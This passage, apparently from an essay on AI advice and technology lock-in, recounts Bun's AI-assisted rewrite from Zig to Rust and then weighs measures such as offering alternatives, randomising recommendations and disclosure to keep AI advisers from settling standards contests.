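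Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they couldn't fix bugs or add features. He writes that until very recently, the choice of language was a "one-way decision" for a project like Bun.

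Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, he set Claude to work on all 1,448, with up to 64 copies running at once. One copy translated a file, and two others then looked for mistakes in the translation. The first complete version did not work at all, and Claude had to correct about 16,000 errors before it would compile. Sumner merged the new version only when it passed every test on all six platforms that Bun supports.

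The AI use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely compares this to one software engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier American company. At that salary, three engineers would have cost about three times as much and taken about 33 times as long. The $165,000 leaves out Sumner's own time and the 11 rounds of security review that followed.

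The translation introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. Sumner works at Anthropic and used an unreleased version of its model, so he had an interest in a good result. As a partial outside check, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the version of Claude Code on his computer. This indicates that Anthropic was already using the new Bun in a widely installed product, but it doesn't show how reliable the new Bun is.

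Gergely lists three conditions for repeating the success: an engineer who is motivated and knows the program very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. Bun's tests contain over a million checks. They are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could be run on both the Zig and the Rust version. Many older programs lack comparable tests, so their owners would find it much harder to know whether a translation was correct.

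Even so, rewriting one program is far easier than moving a network of users. Bun's owner could decide alone to rewrite it in Rust. Bun's users still write JavaScript and type the same commands, so none of them had to learn Rust or wait for anyone else to switch. Changing a shared record format is harder because a firm's partners must still be able to read its files.

Suppose a rival format would be worth $20,000 more to a firm than its present one if its partners could read both equally well. Converting the firm's records by hand costs $50,000, and losing compatibility with its partners costs $30,000. If AI cuts the cost of conversion to $5,000, the firm's position changes as follows:

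| How the firm switches | Cost of conversion | Lost compatibility | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, by hand | $50,000 | $30,000 | Loses $60,000 |
| Alone, with AI | $5,000 | $30,000 | Loses $15,000 |
| Alone, with AI and an adapter that preserves most compatibility | $5,000 | $10,000 | Gains $5,000 |
| With AI, at the same time as its partners | $5,000 | $0 | Gains $15,000 |

Cheap conversion removes most of the loss but doesn't make it worthwhile for a firm to switch alone. AI would do more to weaken lock-in if it could also write reliable adapters. An AI adviser with many clients might even help them move together, because the same consistent advice that could help establish a standard can also give each firm a reason to expect the others to switch.

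If AI makes switching easier for everyone, users of small standards may move to the leading one sooner, so easier switching does not necessarily help small standards. Bun, for example, moved from a niche language to a much more widely used one, although Sumner's reason was memory safety, not popularity.

### Measures aimed at the advice

Preventing AI advice from settling a contest may be easier than undoing the result. Several measures could help, but they appear to be untested against this problem, so the evidence for them comes from models and from experiments with other kinds of influence. The random walk with barriers at 20 gives a rough idea of their effects. In that model, advice that 10 per cent of adopters follow raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 98 per cent.

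An AI system could help prevent early lock-in by describing two or three suitable tools instead of naming one. In van de Rijt's experiments, false leads usually faded when people could compare both options, and were more likely to last when most newcomers saw only one. But the Music Lab results suggest that list order also influences people's choices. If followers choose the first of two options 60 per cent of the time, and A always comes first, A still wins 69 per cent of contests. The system should therefore also vary the order.

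Offering alternatives gives users more to read. Many people ask for advice because they can't judge the options themselves, and they may just take the first one. A coding agent that installs tools without asking would also have to stop and wait for an answer. It makes sense to interrupt users only for choices that are hard to reverse, such as a database or a file format.

**Varying recommendations among equally good options.** When several options would serve equally well, the system could pick one at random, separately for each organisation. A single random pick given to everyone would have the same effect as a fixed preference. Members of the same organisation should still get the same answer, because they need to work together.

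Random recommendations return A's chance of winning to 50 per cent, but they don't prevent lock-in, and they make the contest longer. When 10 per cent of adopters follow advice to choose A, the contest ends after 193 adoptions on average and leaves about 86 people with the losing option. With random advice, those figures rise to 400 and 190. If the options are equally good, this delay may do more harm than an arbitrary winner. Electronics companies avoided such contests for compact discs and DVDs by agreeing on a common standard before selling them.

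Randomising recommendations can do harm if the options only look equal. An even split gives no extra support to a slightly better option, so chance may select the worse one. A developer who chooses this policy needs some evidence that the options are equally good, and should stop randomising when users' experience reveals a difference.

With little direct effort, an agent could tell users when its developer owns or has a financial interest in a tool the agent recommends. Sumner's article opens with such a disclosure. Disclosure may lead users to look more carefully at the alternatives, and it lets outsiders check whether the agent favours its developer's products.

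Disclosure may also have little effect on which standard wins. If it led half of the followers to ignore the advice and choose for themselves, the share following the advice would fall from 10 to 5 per cent, but A would still win 88 per cent of the time. Disclosure also does nothing about a preference that comes from training data. Claude Code's shift from Prisma to Drizzle could influence a market even if Anthropic had no financial interest in either.

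To check whether AI systems share preferences, developers or independent researchers could send the same open-ended requests to many systems before each release and compare the answers. The surveys of coding agents show that this is practical. The tests would have to be repeated often because preferences can change completely between releases. Researchers would also need to know how many people use each system, because a strong preference matters little in a system that few people use.

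AI systems may share a preference simply because one product is better. To check, researchers could include tasks that suit the less popular option and see whether the systems still recommend the favourite, as Twist and colleagues did with projects that suited Python poorly. Publishing the results could hasten the lock-in that the test was meant to prevent, because readers who learn that every major system recommends one product may expect it to win and adopt it for that reason.

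Organisations could postpone choices that are hard to reverse until they know more. This applies David's idea of an open policy window to individual adopters. But David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, warned that postponing formal standards slows the use of technologies that depend on compatibility. Meanwhile, an informal standard may emerge and turn out to be a poor one.

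Rapid progress makes waiting more tempting. David noted that people may put off buying a new technology if they expect a better version soon. If everyone who expects better AI advice next year delays their choice, experience accumulates more slowly, and next year's AI advisers have less to learn from.

Adopters can avoid much of this delay by choosing now and making it easier to switch later. Bun's tests made it easier to move away from Zig, the language it was written in, because they described what the program should do without depending on Zig. A firm that adopts a record format could likewise check, before it starts, that it can export all its records in a form other systems can read. It would have to pay for this check and repeat it as the format changes, but it could join a common standard early without making a later change prohibitively expensive.
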